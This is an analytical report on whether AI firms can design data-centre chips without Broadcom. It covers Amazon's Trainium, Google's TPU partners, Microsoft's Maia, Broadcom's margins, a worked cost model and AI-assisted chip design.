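Amazon handles more of its chip production itself than OpenAI does. Its Trainium3 chip comes in two versions with separate sets of masks. Alchip owns the masks for one version, Anita, and buys the components from TSMC. Amazon's Annapurna owns the masks for the other, Mariana, and buys the components itself. Patel and colleagues expected most Trainium3 chips to be Marianas.

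Mariana is literally customer-owned tooling, because Amazon owns the tooling. But it falls short of what Tan thinks is many years away, since Alchip did about as much design work on Mariana as on Anita. Amazon did take over the dealings with suppliers, and a company that buys its own wafers normally bears the loss when chips fail. Amazon has thus taken on much of what Tan described in March as the hard part, volume production at an acceptable cost and yield, though it still pays a contractor for the layout.

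Amazon's experience with Marvell gives Tan's claim some support. According to Patel and colleagues, Marvell took far too long over Trainium2 and had trouble with the interposer, the layer of fine wiring that joins the processor to its memory. Alchip had to step in. The Next Platform's *Trainium* page describes Marvell's bets on packaging and connections for cloud companies that want to design chips but lack the expertise to finish them. If a specialist had this much difficulty, advanced packaging is probably as hard as Tan says. Yet Amazon still received more than a million of the chips, and it replaced Marvell with Alchip for the next generation.

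### A way round the fastest SerDes

Amazon has also avoided one of the obstacles that make Broadcom valuable. Where Jalapeño has 32 very fast lanes, Trainium3 uses 144 slower ones to reach neighbouring chips, and they follow PCI Express, a standard found in ordinary servers:

Trainium3: 144 lanes × 64 gigabits per second ≈ 1,150 gigabytes per second

That is more than Jalapeño's 800 gigabytes per second, and any chip designer can license the circuits. But Amazon needs many more wires and more space along the chip's edge.

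This solution will not last, because the UALink version of Trainium4 needs lanes about three times as fast. UALink is an open standard for connecting AI processors, so Amazon can look for a supplier of the circuits. For the other version, Amazon would attach a small extra die that uses NVLink, the connection technology in Nvidia's systems. Patel and colleagues warned that fitting and testing this die could delay the chip, partly because Nvidia's specialists would be busy with Nvidia's products. Amazon can solve the SerDes problem by buying the technology, but it then depends on another company's engineers and schedule.

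### How many Trainium chips are in use, and who uses them?

Amazon gave the figure of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in February 2026, when customers had already reserved all of its Trainium2 capacity. daily.dev's *An exclusive tour of Amazon’s Trainium lab*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, gives the same number for three generations of Trainium combined. Amazon's own statement is the better source.

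In October 2026 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, according to Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*:

31,536,000 seconds in a year ÷ 14 ≈ 2.25 million accelerators a year

Jassy did not say whose accelerators he meant, so the figure presumably includes Nvidia's. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years, or about a million a year. If AWS kept to its October pace, it would also add roughly 1.25 million non-Nvidia accelerators a year, mostly Trainium. The true number could be quite different, because Amazon expects to spend much more in 2027 and will not install GPUs at an even rate. But the estimate suggests that Amazon is adding Trainium chips about as fast as OpenAI plans to add Jalapeños in 2027.

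Anthropic is the largest known user of Trainium. daily.dev reports that Anthropic's Claude models run on more than a million Trainium2 chips, which would be over two-thirds of Amazon's total. According to *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026), Anthropic uses Trainium2 and Trainium3 to answer customers' requests and to generate the practice attempts that a model learns from in reinforcement learning. Trainium2 also runs most of the workload for Bedrock, the AWS service through which businesses use AI models from several developers.

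OpenAI has agreed to use 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity as part of a $50 billion deal, according to daily.dev. Amazon confirmed in July that both labs had made multiyear, multi-gigawatt commitments. Tan expects these labs to be his two largest XPU customers in 2028, but both are also paying to use Trainium, which Amazon developed without Broadcom.

Trainium's share of Amazon's chip revenue is hard to isolate because Amazon reports revenue for its chips business as a whole. In July the business was bringing in more than $25 billion a year. In Amazon's April shareholder letter, Jassy wrote that the total covers Graviton, Trainium and Nitro, and comes from renting out computers that contain the chips. He estimated that a separate company selling the year's output would have revenue of about $50 billion. Broadcom's XPU sales, at $12 billion a quarter, are about the same over a year. Jassy's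 estimate shows that Annapurna has become a very large chipmaker, but not which company is ahead, because it is hypothetical and includes chips that don't run AI models. For Trainium alone, MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* lists more than $225 billion in customer commitments.

One objection is that Amazon isn't really an AI firm. It does develop large models. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters that anybody can download. But Amazon is mainly a cloud company, which helps its chip programme because it can rent a chip to thousands of customers, whereas a lab has to find enough work for the chip itself. Amazon's success is therefore better evidence of what Google or Microsoft could do than of what Anthropic could.

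Amazon also intends to sell the chips. Since December 2025 Annapurna has belonged to a separate organisation that reports to Jassy and has its own profit and loss account. Xie and colleagues report that Amazon will begin selling Trainium3 to outside buyers in 2027. Jassy is aiming for the end of that year, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. An AI lab could then install Trainium in its own data centre instead of a Broadcom XPU. If Amazon keeps to its plan, Trainium, which began as an in-house project, will compete for Broadcom's customers within two years of Tan's March forecast.

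### Google and its two partners

Google has more experience with its own AI processors than any other AI firm, but it still uses design partners. It began using TPUs in its data centres in 2015. Its engineers decide the architecture and write the compiler, which translates a model into instructions for the chip. They also design the systems that join thousands of TPUs, including switches that use tiny mirrors to redirect light from one rack to another. Broadcom has continued to complete the chips, supply the SerDes and manage production.

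A decade of this could mean that Google cannot do Broadcom's part, or that it has never had enough reason to try. Google developed its early Tensor phone processors with Samsung and relied heavily on Samsung's designs, but in 2025 it switched to a Tensor chip that was much more its own work and that TSMC manufactured. This suggests that Google can take over a partner's work when it wants to, at least on a small chip without HBM. A TPU is a much harder chip, and a delay would cost Google far more.

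Google has reduced its dependence on Broadcom by adding another partner. In the eighth generation, Broadcom works on the TPU 8i, for inference, and MediaTek on the TPU 8t, for training. The 8i shipped first although work on the 8t had started earlier, and in September Tan cited this as a sign of how difficult such chips are. In StatementDog's transcript, he does not say when work on either chip started or how far behind MediaTek was.

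Broadcom's greater experience is one possible reason for the order. Broadcom had just finished Ironwood, another TPU for inference, and could build on that design, while MediaTek had no previous TPU of its own to adapt. If so, Tan is right that a beginner is slower, even when the beginner is a large chip company, but the gap should narrow once MediaTek has a TPU of its own to reuse.

The chips also do different jobs. The 8t is for training, which uses a very large group of chips that must work in sync, so a small fault in the links between them can delay the whole group. The 8i is for inference, which usually uses a smaller group. The 8t may therefore have needed more time, whoever designed it. Google could also have wanted the 8i first, because Anthropic alone plans to install 5 gigawatts of them in 2027.

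Google's later decisions do not suggest that it has lost confidence in MediaTek. Kuo reported in November that Google had shifted planned orders for 2027 from the 8i towards the 8t, and a customer would be unlikely to move volume to a partner it expected to fail. Google now seems to trust a second company with large orders, but that does not show whether it could finish a TPU alone.

### Microsoft's Maia

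Microsoft's record is closer to what Tan predicts. The company announced its first AI processor, Maia 100, in November 2023 and its successor, Maia 200, in January 2026. In between, The Information reported that Microsoft had postponed mass production of the newer chip by at least six months because of unexpected design changes, a shortage of staff and the departure of engineers. Tan's list of difficulties begins with hiring specialised designers, and Microsoft struggled to keep them despite its wealth.

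TSMC makes Microsoft's Maia 200 with a 3-nanometre process. Microsoft announced that it first installed the chip in data centres near Des Moines, Iowa, but gave no number of chips, so Maia 200 cannot be used as a counterexample to Tan's claim about scale.

Microsoft has apparently had outside help as well. Analysts have linked its Maia programme to Marvell and Global Unichip, a Taiwanese design company partly owned by TSMC. Microsoft may also be moving towards Broadcom, although Google has been moving some of its work away. The Information reported in December 2025 that Microsoft was discussing future chips with Broadcom, and Microsoft is likely to buy many of the Jalapeño chips that Broadcom supplies to OpenAI.

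### Tesla and Huawei

Tesla has put AI processors of its own design in its cars since 2019, and Samsung has manufactured millions of them. They are poor evidence against Tan's claim because they don't need the advanced packaging and large networks that make data centre processors so difficult. Each one runs Tesla's driving software inside a single car, uses ordinary memory instead of HBM, and does not have to share a model with thousands of other chips.

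Huawei, the Chinese technology company, is a better counterexample. It develops large AI models, and its subsidiary HiSilicon designs the Ascend processors that run them in data centres. Huawei makes Ascends in the hundreds of thousands, largely at the Chinese foundry SMIC, and American export controls prevent it from hiring Broadcom. But Tan was talking about AI developers that take up chip design, and Huawei was already an established chip designer when it started developing AI. HiSilicon has been designing chips for more than 20 years, for phones and network equipment as well as AI.

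### Do chips made without Broadcom offer at most half the performance?

When Harlan Sur questioned him in March, Tan said that customer-owned tooling efforts offered at most half the performance of Broadcom's chips. He did not say which chips he was comparing. Ironwood is the fairest Broadcom chip to use because Google made it available to customers within weeks of Trainium3 and a few months before Maia 200. The table gives each company's rating for calculations with 8-bit numbers, a format AI models often use. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second.

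| | Ironwood | Trainium3 | Maia 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design partner | Broadcom | Alchip | Not Broadcom |
| Peak speed, 8-bit | 4.6 petaflops | 2.5 petaflops | Over 5 petaflops |
| HBM capacity | 192 GB | 144 GB | 216 GB |
| HBM speed | 7.4 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s | 7 TB/s |

3DTested reports the peak speed of Trainium3 and places the chip ahead of Nvidia's H200 but behind the newer Blackwell. Its memory speed follows from the details that Patel and colleagues give. It has four HBM stacks, each with 1,024 data connections that carry 9.6 gigabits per second:

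4 × 1,024 × 9.6 ÷ 8 ≈ 4,900 gigabytes per second

Sur was nearly right about Trainium3's peak speed, which is 55% of Ironwood's. He was further off on memory, because Trainium3's has two-thirds of the speed and three-quarters of the capacity of Ironwood's. Memory often limits how fast a language model can write its answer. Maia 200 roughly matches Ironwood on all three measures, so his premise is wrong for that chip.

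Peak speed is also a poor guide to how a chip performs in use. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026), in *AWS Challenger*, found that Trainium3 can use the full speed of its memory even when it fetches data in small pieces, which Nvidia's GPUs cannot do. They also replayed recorded sessions of AI coding agents on Trainium3 and other accelerators, and compared how much work each did for its total cost at different response speeds. Trainium3 beat all the others except Nvidia's Vera Rubin.

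EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports a test using GLM, an openly available model with 744 billion parameters. At best, Trainium3 did 2.28 times as much work per dollar as the GB300, though its headline lead was only 4%. Nvidia's system started answering sooner, which matters to a person waiting for a response.

Annapurna's engineers explained the chip to the testers and helped validate the experiments, so Amazon had some influence on how well its chip performed. The benchmark software is public, which limits how far this could distort the result. Cost is a bigger uncertainty, because Amazon does not publish what it pays for a Trainium and any ranking by cost depends on the testers' estimates.

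Even with these doubts, the result weakens Tan's argument that a "good enough" chip loses. Trainium3 has barely half of Ironwood's peak speed, but it can still run a model more cheaply than Nvidia's GB300. Tan's argument holds better when electricity is the limit, but the Trainium3 results cover cost, so they do not settle that case.

The published results don't show whether Trainium3 or Jalapeño is better, even though both chips were compared with the GB300. OpenAI tested Jalapeño on different models, with prompts and answers of fixed length, and measured work per kilowatt. The Trainium3 test used long coding sessions, in which an agent repeatedly calls other programs and reads the results. A chip can do well in one of these tests and badly in the other.

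Trainium3 also has a software weakness that isn't reflected in its peak speeds. Chen and Patel tried the chip for a couple of weeks in the autumn of 2026 and liked it, but they ran into bugs and judged its software much less mature than Nvidia's. This was a particular handicap in research, where people keep changing a model's design and need software that can handle almost anything. Anthropic avoids the problem by writing its own low-level programs for Trainium. A smaller customer might find that too much work, which would make the chip less useful to it than the benchmark suggests.

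### Is Broadcom 12 to 18 months ahead?

Sur's estimate of Broadcom's lead fits Amazon's next chip rather well. Broadcom began production shipments of the TPU 8i between May and early August 2026. AWS expects Trainium4 servers to start arriving in its data centres in the second half of 2027, which is 11 to 19 months later. The gap between chip shipments is probably somewhat shorter, because chips ship before complete servers arrive.

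The two chips seem to belong to the same generation. Tan says the 8i is at least comparable with Vera Rubin. Haranas reports that Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, said in his keynote at the company's re:Invent conference that Trainium4 would have ten times the 4-bit speed of Trainium3, five times the memory speed and twice the memory.

Trainium3 is no faster with 4-bit numbers than with 8-bit ones, so those multiples give Trainium4 about 25 petaflops and 25 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Nvidia rates Vera Rubin's GPU at 50 petaflops and 22 terabytes per second. Trainium4 would again have about half the peak speed of the leading chip, but this time with slightly faster memory.

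Amazon has also rented out Nvidia's Vera Rubin since 1 December 2026. Amazon's own comparable chip will follow 7 to 13 months later, which puts it about a year behind Nvidia.

So far, Amazon's customers have accepted a slower chip, partly because computing capacity is so scarce that they will use almost any good AI chip. They had reserved nearly all of Trainium3 by April 2026, when Ironwood was already on the market. If supply caught up with demand, being a year behind would hurt Amazon more, and it would have to compete on price.

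### Do such efforts rarely succeed?

Sur's remaining premise was that few attempts at customer-owned tooling had ever succeeded. The best-known exception is Apple. It bought the chip design company P.A. Semi in 2008, put its first own-brand processor in the iPad and iPhone in 2010, and began replacing Intel's processors in its Mac computers in 2020. Its engineers complete the designs, and TSMC now makes the chips in the hundreds of millions. The modem, which connects a phone to the mobile network, took much longer. Apple bought Intel's modem business in 2019 and, even with excellent engineers, didn't ship its first modem until 2025. Later that year it replaced a Broadcom wireless chip with its own in the iPhone 17, so Tan has already lost work to a customer that learned to do it. Apple shows that a determined buyer can become a leading chip designer, but its chips need neither HBM nor a network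 of thousands of processors, and it could spread its costs over far more units than an AI lab can.

Amazon has succeeded commercially with its own AI processors for data centres, while Meta cancelled an early chip and Microsoft's arrived late. Sur was right that developing such chips is difficult, but there have been too few attempts to say how often a well-funded one fails.

### Which cases count against Tan?

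| Firm | Did it do without Broadcom? | Did it do without any design partner? | Did it reach volume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | No, but it buys most of the parts itself | Yes, 1.4 million Trainium2 chips |
| Google | Only for the TPU 8t | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Apparently | Apparently not | Microsoft gave no number |
| Tesla | Yes | Apparently | Yes, in cars |
| Huawei | Yes | Yes | Yes |

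Huawei contradicts the headline claim that AI companies cannot make their own chips. It is much weaker evidence against what Tan said about AI developers, because it had designed chips for decades. Google's use of MediaTek shows only that Broadcom has a rival, and Microsoft's delays and reported talks with Broadcom support Tan.

Amazon is the hardest case for Tan's claim. It has deployed an AI chip on a scale that he said was very difficult to reach, it owns the masks for most of the latest generation, and two of Broadcom's own customers use the chip. Amazon still has a design partner, Alchip, but Alchip's role is much narrower than Broadcom's at OpenAI. Amazon has split the partner's job into pieces, kept some, licensed others and hired a contractor for the layout. In his forecast, Tan treats the job as a whole that a customer either buys or takes over.

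The best evidence for Tan's claim is how long Amazon took. Amazon bought Annapurna ten years before it released Trainium3, and Annapurna spent much of that time on simpler chips. A lab that bought a similar start-up today and learned at the same pace would have its equivalent of Trainium3 in late 2036.

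## When would it pay an AI firm to drop its design partner?

Amazon has shown that a firm can replace Broadcom with its own engineers and a cheaper contractor, though doing so took years. A firm that drops its partner saves the partner's profit but has to pay for engineers, licences, masks and parts itself. It also bears the loss if the chip is faulty or late, and that loss can exceed all the other costs combined.

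### How much of the price is Broadcom's profit?

Broadcom does not publish its profit on XPUs, but it does give a gross margin for all its chips, the share of revenue left after production costs. According to StatementDog's transcript of the September 2026 call, Amie Thuener first put this at about 76% and later corrected it to about 67%. The lower figure fits her other numbers, operating expenses of 6% of chip revenue and an operating margin of 61%.

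XPUs earn less than the average because they contain memory that Broadcom buys from other companies. Counterpoint Research estimates that Broadcom adds 15–20% to the cost of the HBM, far less than it earns on its own technology. As an illustration, suppose Broadcom sells its own part of a processor for $10,000, makes $7,000 of gross profit on it, and adds 17.5% to the cost of the memory:

| Cost of memory | Price of the processor | Gross profit | Gross margin |
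|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $7,000 | 70% |
| $4,000 | $14,700 | $7,700 | 52% |
| $8,000 | $19,400 | $8,400 | 43% |

As the memory gets more expensive, Broadcom's margin falls but its profit on each processor rises. The Next Platform's *Broadcom May Become The Biggest Counterbalance To Nvidia* called custom AI chips "an inherently less profitable business", which is true per dollar of sales. But Broadcom's operating margin on all its chips was 60% in the quarter it reported in March and 61% in the one it reported in September, although its custom AI chips had grown much faster than its other products. Revenue was rising faster than the cost of its engineers.

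Outsiders can estimate the margin on XPUs in two ways. *Custom ASIC Is No Longer One Market* (Bajarin, 2026) puts design partners' margins from the teens, for companies that mainly do the later stages of design, to the mid-50s, for those that offer the fullest service. Broadcom is at the upper end.

The other way is to look at what happened when XPU sales jumped. In its report for the quarter that ended on 3 May, Broadcom gave chip revenue of $15.0 billion and costs of $4.6 billion, so its gross profit was $10.4 billion. In the next quarter, revenue was $20.8 billion, and 67% of that is $13.9 billion:

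($13.9 billion − $10.4 billion) ÷ ($20.8 billion − $15.0 billion) ≈ 60%

Nearly all the extra revenue came from XPUs, so 60% is a reasonable estimate of their gross margin if margins on Broadcom's other chips did not change much. The two methods give an estimate of 55–60%.

A customer that leaves could keep only part of that. XPUs made up only 73% of Broadcom's AI revenue, and a firm with its own processor could keep buying the network equipment. At a margin of 55%, Broadcom's gross profit on XPUs is about 40% of what a typical customer pays it. The customer would have to use that 40% to pay for engineers and licences to replace Broadcom's. It might also pay more for wafers, because Broadcom is one of TSMC's largest buyers.

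### What does the firm have to pay for instead?

The most widely quoted figure for design costs comes from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS). Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports its estimate of $725 million for a fairly large chip made with a 2-nanometre process, the newest generation. Earlier IBS estimates, in ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes*, were $217 million for 7 nanometres, $416 million for 5 and $590 million for 3. Those were maximums, so real projects may cost less.

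The $725 million also assumes that the company has no earlier designs to reuse, according to TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*. That makes the figure too high for Broadcom but not unreasonable for an AI lab working alone. About $314 million of it is for software, but a lab such as OpenAI already writes much of its chip's software while working with Broadcom, so dropping Broadcom would add at most the other $411 million or so.

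Actual contracts are smaller still. FuriosaAI, a South Korean AI chip company, is developing its third processor with Broadcom. TrendForce's *Broadcom Partners With FuriosaAI on 2nm AI Chip Reportedly Made by TSMC* (2026) cites an industry estimate of more than 200 billion won (about $140 million) for the contract. This is not the full cost of the chip, because FuriosaAI contributes its own processor technology. Broadcom may also accept a low design fee because it expects to profit from selling the chips. Digital Today gives a similar figure, more than 230 billion won ($160 million), for the entire development of ADT 620, a South Korean design for server chips at 2 nanometres or below.

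Any of Broadcom's large customers can therefore afford a single design. A firm that wants a new chip every year needs a permanent organisation, which costs more. Broadcom spends about $4 billion a year on research and development for all its chips, not counting the shares it gives employees. An AI firm needs only a fraction of that. For $1.5 billion a year, it could employ 1,000 engineers at $800,000 each, including shares, spend $500 million on design software and licences, and set aside $200 million for masks, test chips and a respin.

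Poor yield would add little to the cost of a processor installed in a finished rack. *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (TrendForce, 2025) reports a price of $30,000 for each 2-nanometre wafer. In the earlier example of a processor the size of Jalapeño, a manufacturer needed 2,120 wafers to get 100,000 working chips at the lower defect rate and 3,390 at the higher one, which comes to $640 or $1,020 per chip. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) valued 400,000 of Google's Ironwood processors in finished racks at about $10 billion, or $25,000 each, so an extra $380 would add 1.5%. The greater danger is that the firm cannot get the 1,270 extra wafers in time.

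### Supply commitments

Broadcom also carries a large financial risk for its customers. As of 3 May 2026, it had $128.1 billion of binding purchase commitments, mostly for inventory, with $55.2 billion falling in its 2027 financial year and $72.9 billion in 2028. It had to make these purchases whether or not its customers still wanted the chips.

A firm that dealt directly with suppliers would probably have to make similar commitments. If it wanted half of the 10 gigawatts that Broadcom's customers plan for 2027, its share of that year's commitments would be about $28 billion. If all went well, the firm would use the parts, so this would not be an extra cost. If its chip was late, it would still have to pay for them. It could resell standard memory, probably without much trouble during a shortage, but nobody else could use substrates made for its design.

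Google and Meta could commit to such sums, but Anthropic and OpenAI, which already need help to finance Broadcom's chips, would find it much harder. For them, part of Broadcom's margin pays for its credit with suppliers as well as its engineering.

### A worked example

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast for any firm. Suppose a lab installs 5 gigawatts in a year, as Anthropic plans to do in 2027, and pays Broadcom $11.5 billion per gigawatt, the figure that Stacy Rasgon calculated from Tan's forecasts. By leaving, the lab saves 15% of its bill and spends $1.5 billion on its own effort:

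5 × $11.5 billion = $57.5 billion

15% × $57.5 billion − $1.5 billion ≈ $7.1 billion

A gain of $7.1 billion a year would be very attractive if the new chips were certain to arrive on time. But by Tan's estimate, each gigawatt could earn the lab $30 billion a year. Assume that running one costs $10 billion a year, which the lab doesn't spend while the building is empty. A six-month delay then loses:

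5 × ($30 billion − $10 billion) × ½ = $50 billion

Leaving Broadcom pays only if the expected loss is smaller than the gain:

$7.1 billion ÷ $50 billion ≈ 14%

So the lab should leave Broadcom only if doing so raises the chance of a six-month delay by less than about 14 percentage points. The threshold applies to the added chance because Broadcom's chips can be late too.

The lab could also fill the gap with GPUs. If they cost twice as much as Broadcom's chips, buying half a year's supply would add about $29 billion to the bill and raise the limit to about 25%. That assumes Nvidia has 2.5 gigawatts of GPUs to sell at short notice, which is doubtful while computing capacity is scarce.

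Two of these assumptions matter a great deal. Tan's own estimate of Broadcom's revenue was $20–30 billion per gigawatt, about twice the figure used here. The saving could also be well above 15%. Suppose Broadcom's XPU margin is 55%, so that an XPU priced at $100 costs Broadcom $45 to produce. A contractor with a 15% margin and the same production costs would charge about $53. Since XPUs are 73% of the bill, the customer would save about a third of the total before paying for its own engineers and licences. The next table shows the largest added chance of a six-month delay at which leaving would still pay:

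| Saving on the whole bill | At $11.5 billion per GW | At $25 billion per GW |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 10% |
| 15% | 14% | 35% |
| 30% | 32% | 72% |

A respin alone takes about six months, and Microsoft's Maia 200 slipped by at least that much. If a newcomer had a 50% chance of being six months late and Broadcom had a 20% chance, leaving Broadcom would raise the risk of that delay by 30 percentage points. With a saving of 15%, the lab should then stay if it pays Broadcom $11.5 billion per gigawatt and leave if it pays $25 billion. Tan gave investors the $20–30 billion range to explain that Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt would hold steady, but paying that much also gives his customers a stronger reason to leave.

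The example compares one year's saving with one delay. If the lab installed the same chip for two years, the gain would double and the limit at $11.5 billion would rise from 14% to about 28%. A firm that changes its chip every year, or several times a year as Meta plans to, risks a delay with each new design.

Extra spending on the team has much less effect. If the lab spent $3 billion a year instead of $1.5 billion, the limit would fall from 14% to 11%. The extra money would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a delay by more than three percentage points. A firm leaving Broadcom should therefore pay for duplicate teams, more verification and spare test capacity, even though these would look wasteful in an ordinary engineering budget.

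### Why larger orders do not settle the matter

It seems natural that a firm should bring the work in-house once it buys enough chips. Large orders do spread the cost of engineers and masks over more chips, but they also leave more capacity empty when a chip is late. The calculation can be written as:

p = s·P ÷ L − F ÷ (L·V)

Here p is the largest added chance of delay at which leaving pays, s is the share of the bill saved and P is the price per gigawatt. L is the loss per gigawatt from a delay, F is the yearly cost of the firm's own effort and V is the number of gigawatts installed each year. Volume appears only in the second part of the formula, which shrinks towards zero as V grows. With a saving of 15%, a loss of $10 billion per gigawatt and a yearly cost of $1.5 billion:

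| Gigawatts a year | At $11.5 billion per GW | At $25 billion per GW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Never pays | 8% |
| 1.3 | 6% | 26% |
| 5 | 14% | 35% |
| 10 | 16% | 36% |
| Without limit | 17% | 38% |

Order volume affects the decision mainly up to a few gigawatts a year, and doubling an order from 5 to 10 gigawatts hardly changes it. At the lower price, a firm needs almost 0.9 gigawatts just to cover the cost of its own team, so OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts in 2027 would leave it little margin for error.

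Scarcity has a stronger effect. Suppose the shortage eases and a lab's profit from a gigawatt falls from $20 billion to $10 billion a year. A delay would then cost half as much, and the limit for a 5-gigawatt buyer at the lower price would rise from 14% to 28%. Late buildings have a similar effect. The case for leaving Broadcom could therefore become stronger as AI firms grow less desperate for chips and look for savings.

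### Taking over part of the work

A firm can take over its design partner's work in stages rather than risk all its capacity at once. Bajarin expects large customers to keep hiring outsiders for work that is scarce, risky or urgent, and to take back work they can do at lower cost or with more control. Buying memory is an obvious place to start, since it requires good credit and purchasing staff but no chip layout.

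Counterpoint attributes Google's arrangement with MediaTek mainly to memory costs. For the TPU 8t, Google designs the main computing die and buys the HBM itself, while MediaTek supplies the die for external connections. Google thus avoids Broadcom's 15–20% markup, which applies only to the memory. In the earlier example, the markup on $4,000 of memory was $700, or about 5% of the processor's $14,700 cost. On XPUs worth 73% of a $57.5 billion bill, 5% is about $2 billion a year, which is more than the entire $1.5 billion budget for the lab's own chip effort.

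A second partner can also be worth its cost. By IBS's estimate, another design costs at most $725 million, less than 4% of a $20 billion order. If one chip is late, the customer may be able to buy more of the other, as long as both can run its models and the factories have spare capacity. Counterpoint expected shipments of MediaTek's TPUs to rise from about 400,000 in 2026 to nearly 5 million in 2028, about a quarter of all custom AI processors. If MediaTek comes close to that, Google will have a real alternative to Broadcom without doing all the work itself.

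Firms have less reason to take over the final layout. In the example above, moving from Broadcom to a contractor cut the price of a $100 XPU to $53. Dropping the contractor too would save at most another $8, and the firm would have to hire a layout team. This may be why Amazon still employs Alchip after more than ten years of designing chips. AI firms might never adopt customer-owned tooling in Tan's strict sense, even if they became able to, because replacing Broadcom would already get them most of the savings.

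A firm could also make one modest chip alone and keep its partner for the rest. Suppose the lab in the worked example makes half a gigawatt of its chips alone and buys the other 4.5 gigawatts from Broadcom at the lower price. It saves about $0.9 billion on the half-gigawatt but spends $1.5 billion, for a net cost of about $0.6 billion a year. A six-month delay would cost $5 billion, instead of the $50 billion it would cost if the lab made all its chips alone. A 30% added chance of that delay brings the expected cost to about $2.1 billion. In return, the lab's engineers learn the later stages of design.

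Even if the project never produces a cheaper chip, it could pay for itself by leading Broadcom to lower its prices. The other 4.5 gigawatts cost $51.75 billion, so a discount of about 4% would cover the $2.1 billion. Broadcom has a reason to offer one if it believes the small project could grow.

### The value of being able to leave

Patel and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that this kind of bargaining had already saved OpenAI about 30% on its Nvidia equipment, because OpenAI could threaten to buy Google's TPUs even though it had not yet installed any. They think Nvidia would rather invest in AI labs than cut its prices, since lower prices would reduce its margin and alarm its shareholders.

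Nvidia gets shares in return for its investment, so the 30% is not an ordinary discount. Nvidia may also have had other reasons to invest. The threat was believable because TPUs were a real alternative. Patel and colleagues calculated that an Ironwood TPU cost Google about 44% less to own and run than Nvidia's GB200, even with the "hefty margin" Google paid Broadcom.

AI firms are now putting similar pressure on Broadcom. The company said in its May quarterly report that its largest customers, including buyers of AI chips, had made greater demands over prices and contract terms. Some wanted to lease XPUs or complete racks instead of buying them. Broadcom also listed customer-owned tooling, which Tan had called an overblown hypothesis six months earlier, among the reasons customers might cancel or reduce orders.

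Broadcom can afford large price cuts to keep a customer. If its XPU margin is 55%, it could give the customer the whole 15% saving on its bill and still have a gross margin of about 43% on the chips. It would rarely need to cut that much. In the worked example, an added delay risk of only 10% reduces the lab's expected gain from leaving to about $2.1 billion, so Broadcom could keep the order with a discount of less than 4%.

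If both sides bargain sensibly, most customers will stay with Broadcom for some years and pay less. Tan's forecast would then come true, but partly because Broadcom gave up some profit to keep them. A customer that has already agreed a price for the next two chip generations can use the threat of leaving only when bargaining over the one after that, and a customer with no chip engineers will struggle to make Broadcom believe the threat. This gives Anthropic a reason to build a design team even if it expects to keep using Broadcom.

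Discounts of this kind would be hard to detect in Broadcom's accounts. Thuener expects the company's overall gross margin, including software, to fall from 75% to about 73% in the quarter that ended on 1 November. She attributes the decline to XPUs' growing share of sales and the memory in them, but a price cut of a few percent on XPUs would have much the same effect on the margin.

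## Could AI design tools shorten the wait?

Tan's forecast of "many years" assumes that good chip engineers will stay scarce and that new teams will take a long time to learn the work. AI agents can now write, test and lay out simple chips, so a lab might soon need fewer engineers and less time. But the agents do not speed up manufacturing, and Broadcom's engineers can use them too.

### What Anthropic told investors

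Anthropic's 15-person chip team says Claude is already speeding up engineering and design work, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic is using Claude to design its own AI chips* (2026), which summarises a November report by The Information. Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, also told prospective investors that Claude could shorten the time needed to develop a custom chip, compared with the usual methods at established companies such as Nvidia and AMD. This second claim comes from 金融界's *Anthropic IPO前展示借助Claude加速芯片研发能力，称可缩短定制芯片研发时间* (2026), an AI-generated article on a Chinese financial site, which attributes it to meetings with investors rather than to the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October.

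Neither account gives a figure for the time saved, and Anthropic has not disclosed how far along its design is. Anthropic had reportedly hired 15 people for its chip work by November, and Broadcom is reportedly doing much of the work on the chip. The hiring figure therefore doesn't support 24/7 Wall St.'s comment that 15 people are all a lab needs "when the model does the design work".

Anthropic evidently wants to make Claude better at chip design. 金融界 reports that the company has asked several makers of chip-design software for their proprietary design data to improve its models. SiliconANGLE describes an Anthropic job advertisement for someone to build simulations in which Claude can learn to test new designs, especially by formal verification, which uses mathematical proof. Formal verification is a sensible place to start, because a proof checker can determine whether a model's answer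 is right before a chip is made.

### How much did AI help with Jalapeño?

OpenAI used AI to help design Jalapeño, a working chip. The company reports that its models helped engineers explore different implementations, shorten each round of design and verification, and improve the arithmetic circuits. According to ServeTheHome, the engineers combined an internal model with XLS, a language for describing hardware at a higher level than ordinary logic code. They made major changes up to the day they froze the logic design, which most teams avoid because a late change can undo finished work and introduce new faults.

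The measured gains are in the size of particular circuits. Shan and colleagues report that AI assistance reduced the area of the matrix engines, which do most of a language model's arithmetic, by 10%, and the area of another group of calculating units by 8%. If the matrix engines took up 40% of the processor, for example, the 10% reduction would free 4% of its area. OpenAI used the saved space to fit more computing power into the chip. The new circuits were also faster and used less power than the team's initial versions.

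These comparisons don't show what the same engineers would have achieved with more time and no AI. Business Insider's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* reports a rough answer from Brockman, OpenAI's president, who said the models shortened the schedule by weeks and found about 20 improvements that would have taken people another month. Experts had expected many of these improvements, so the models were doing skilled work faster rather than finding things human designers could not.

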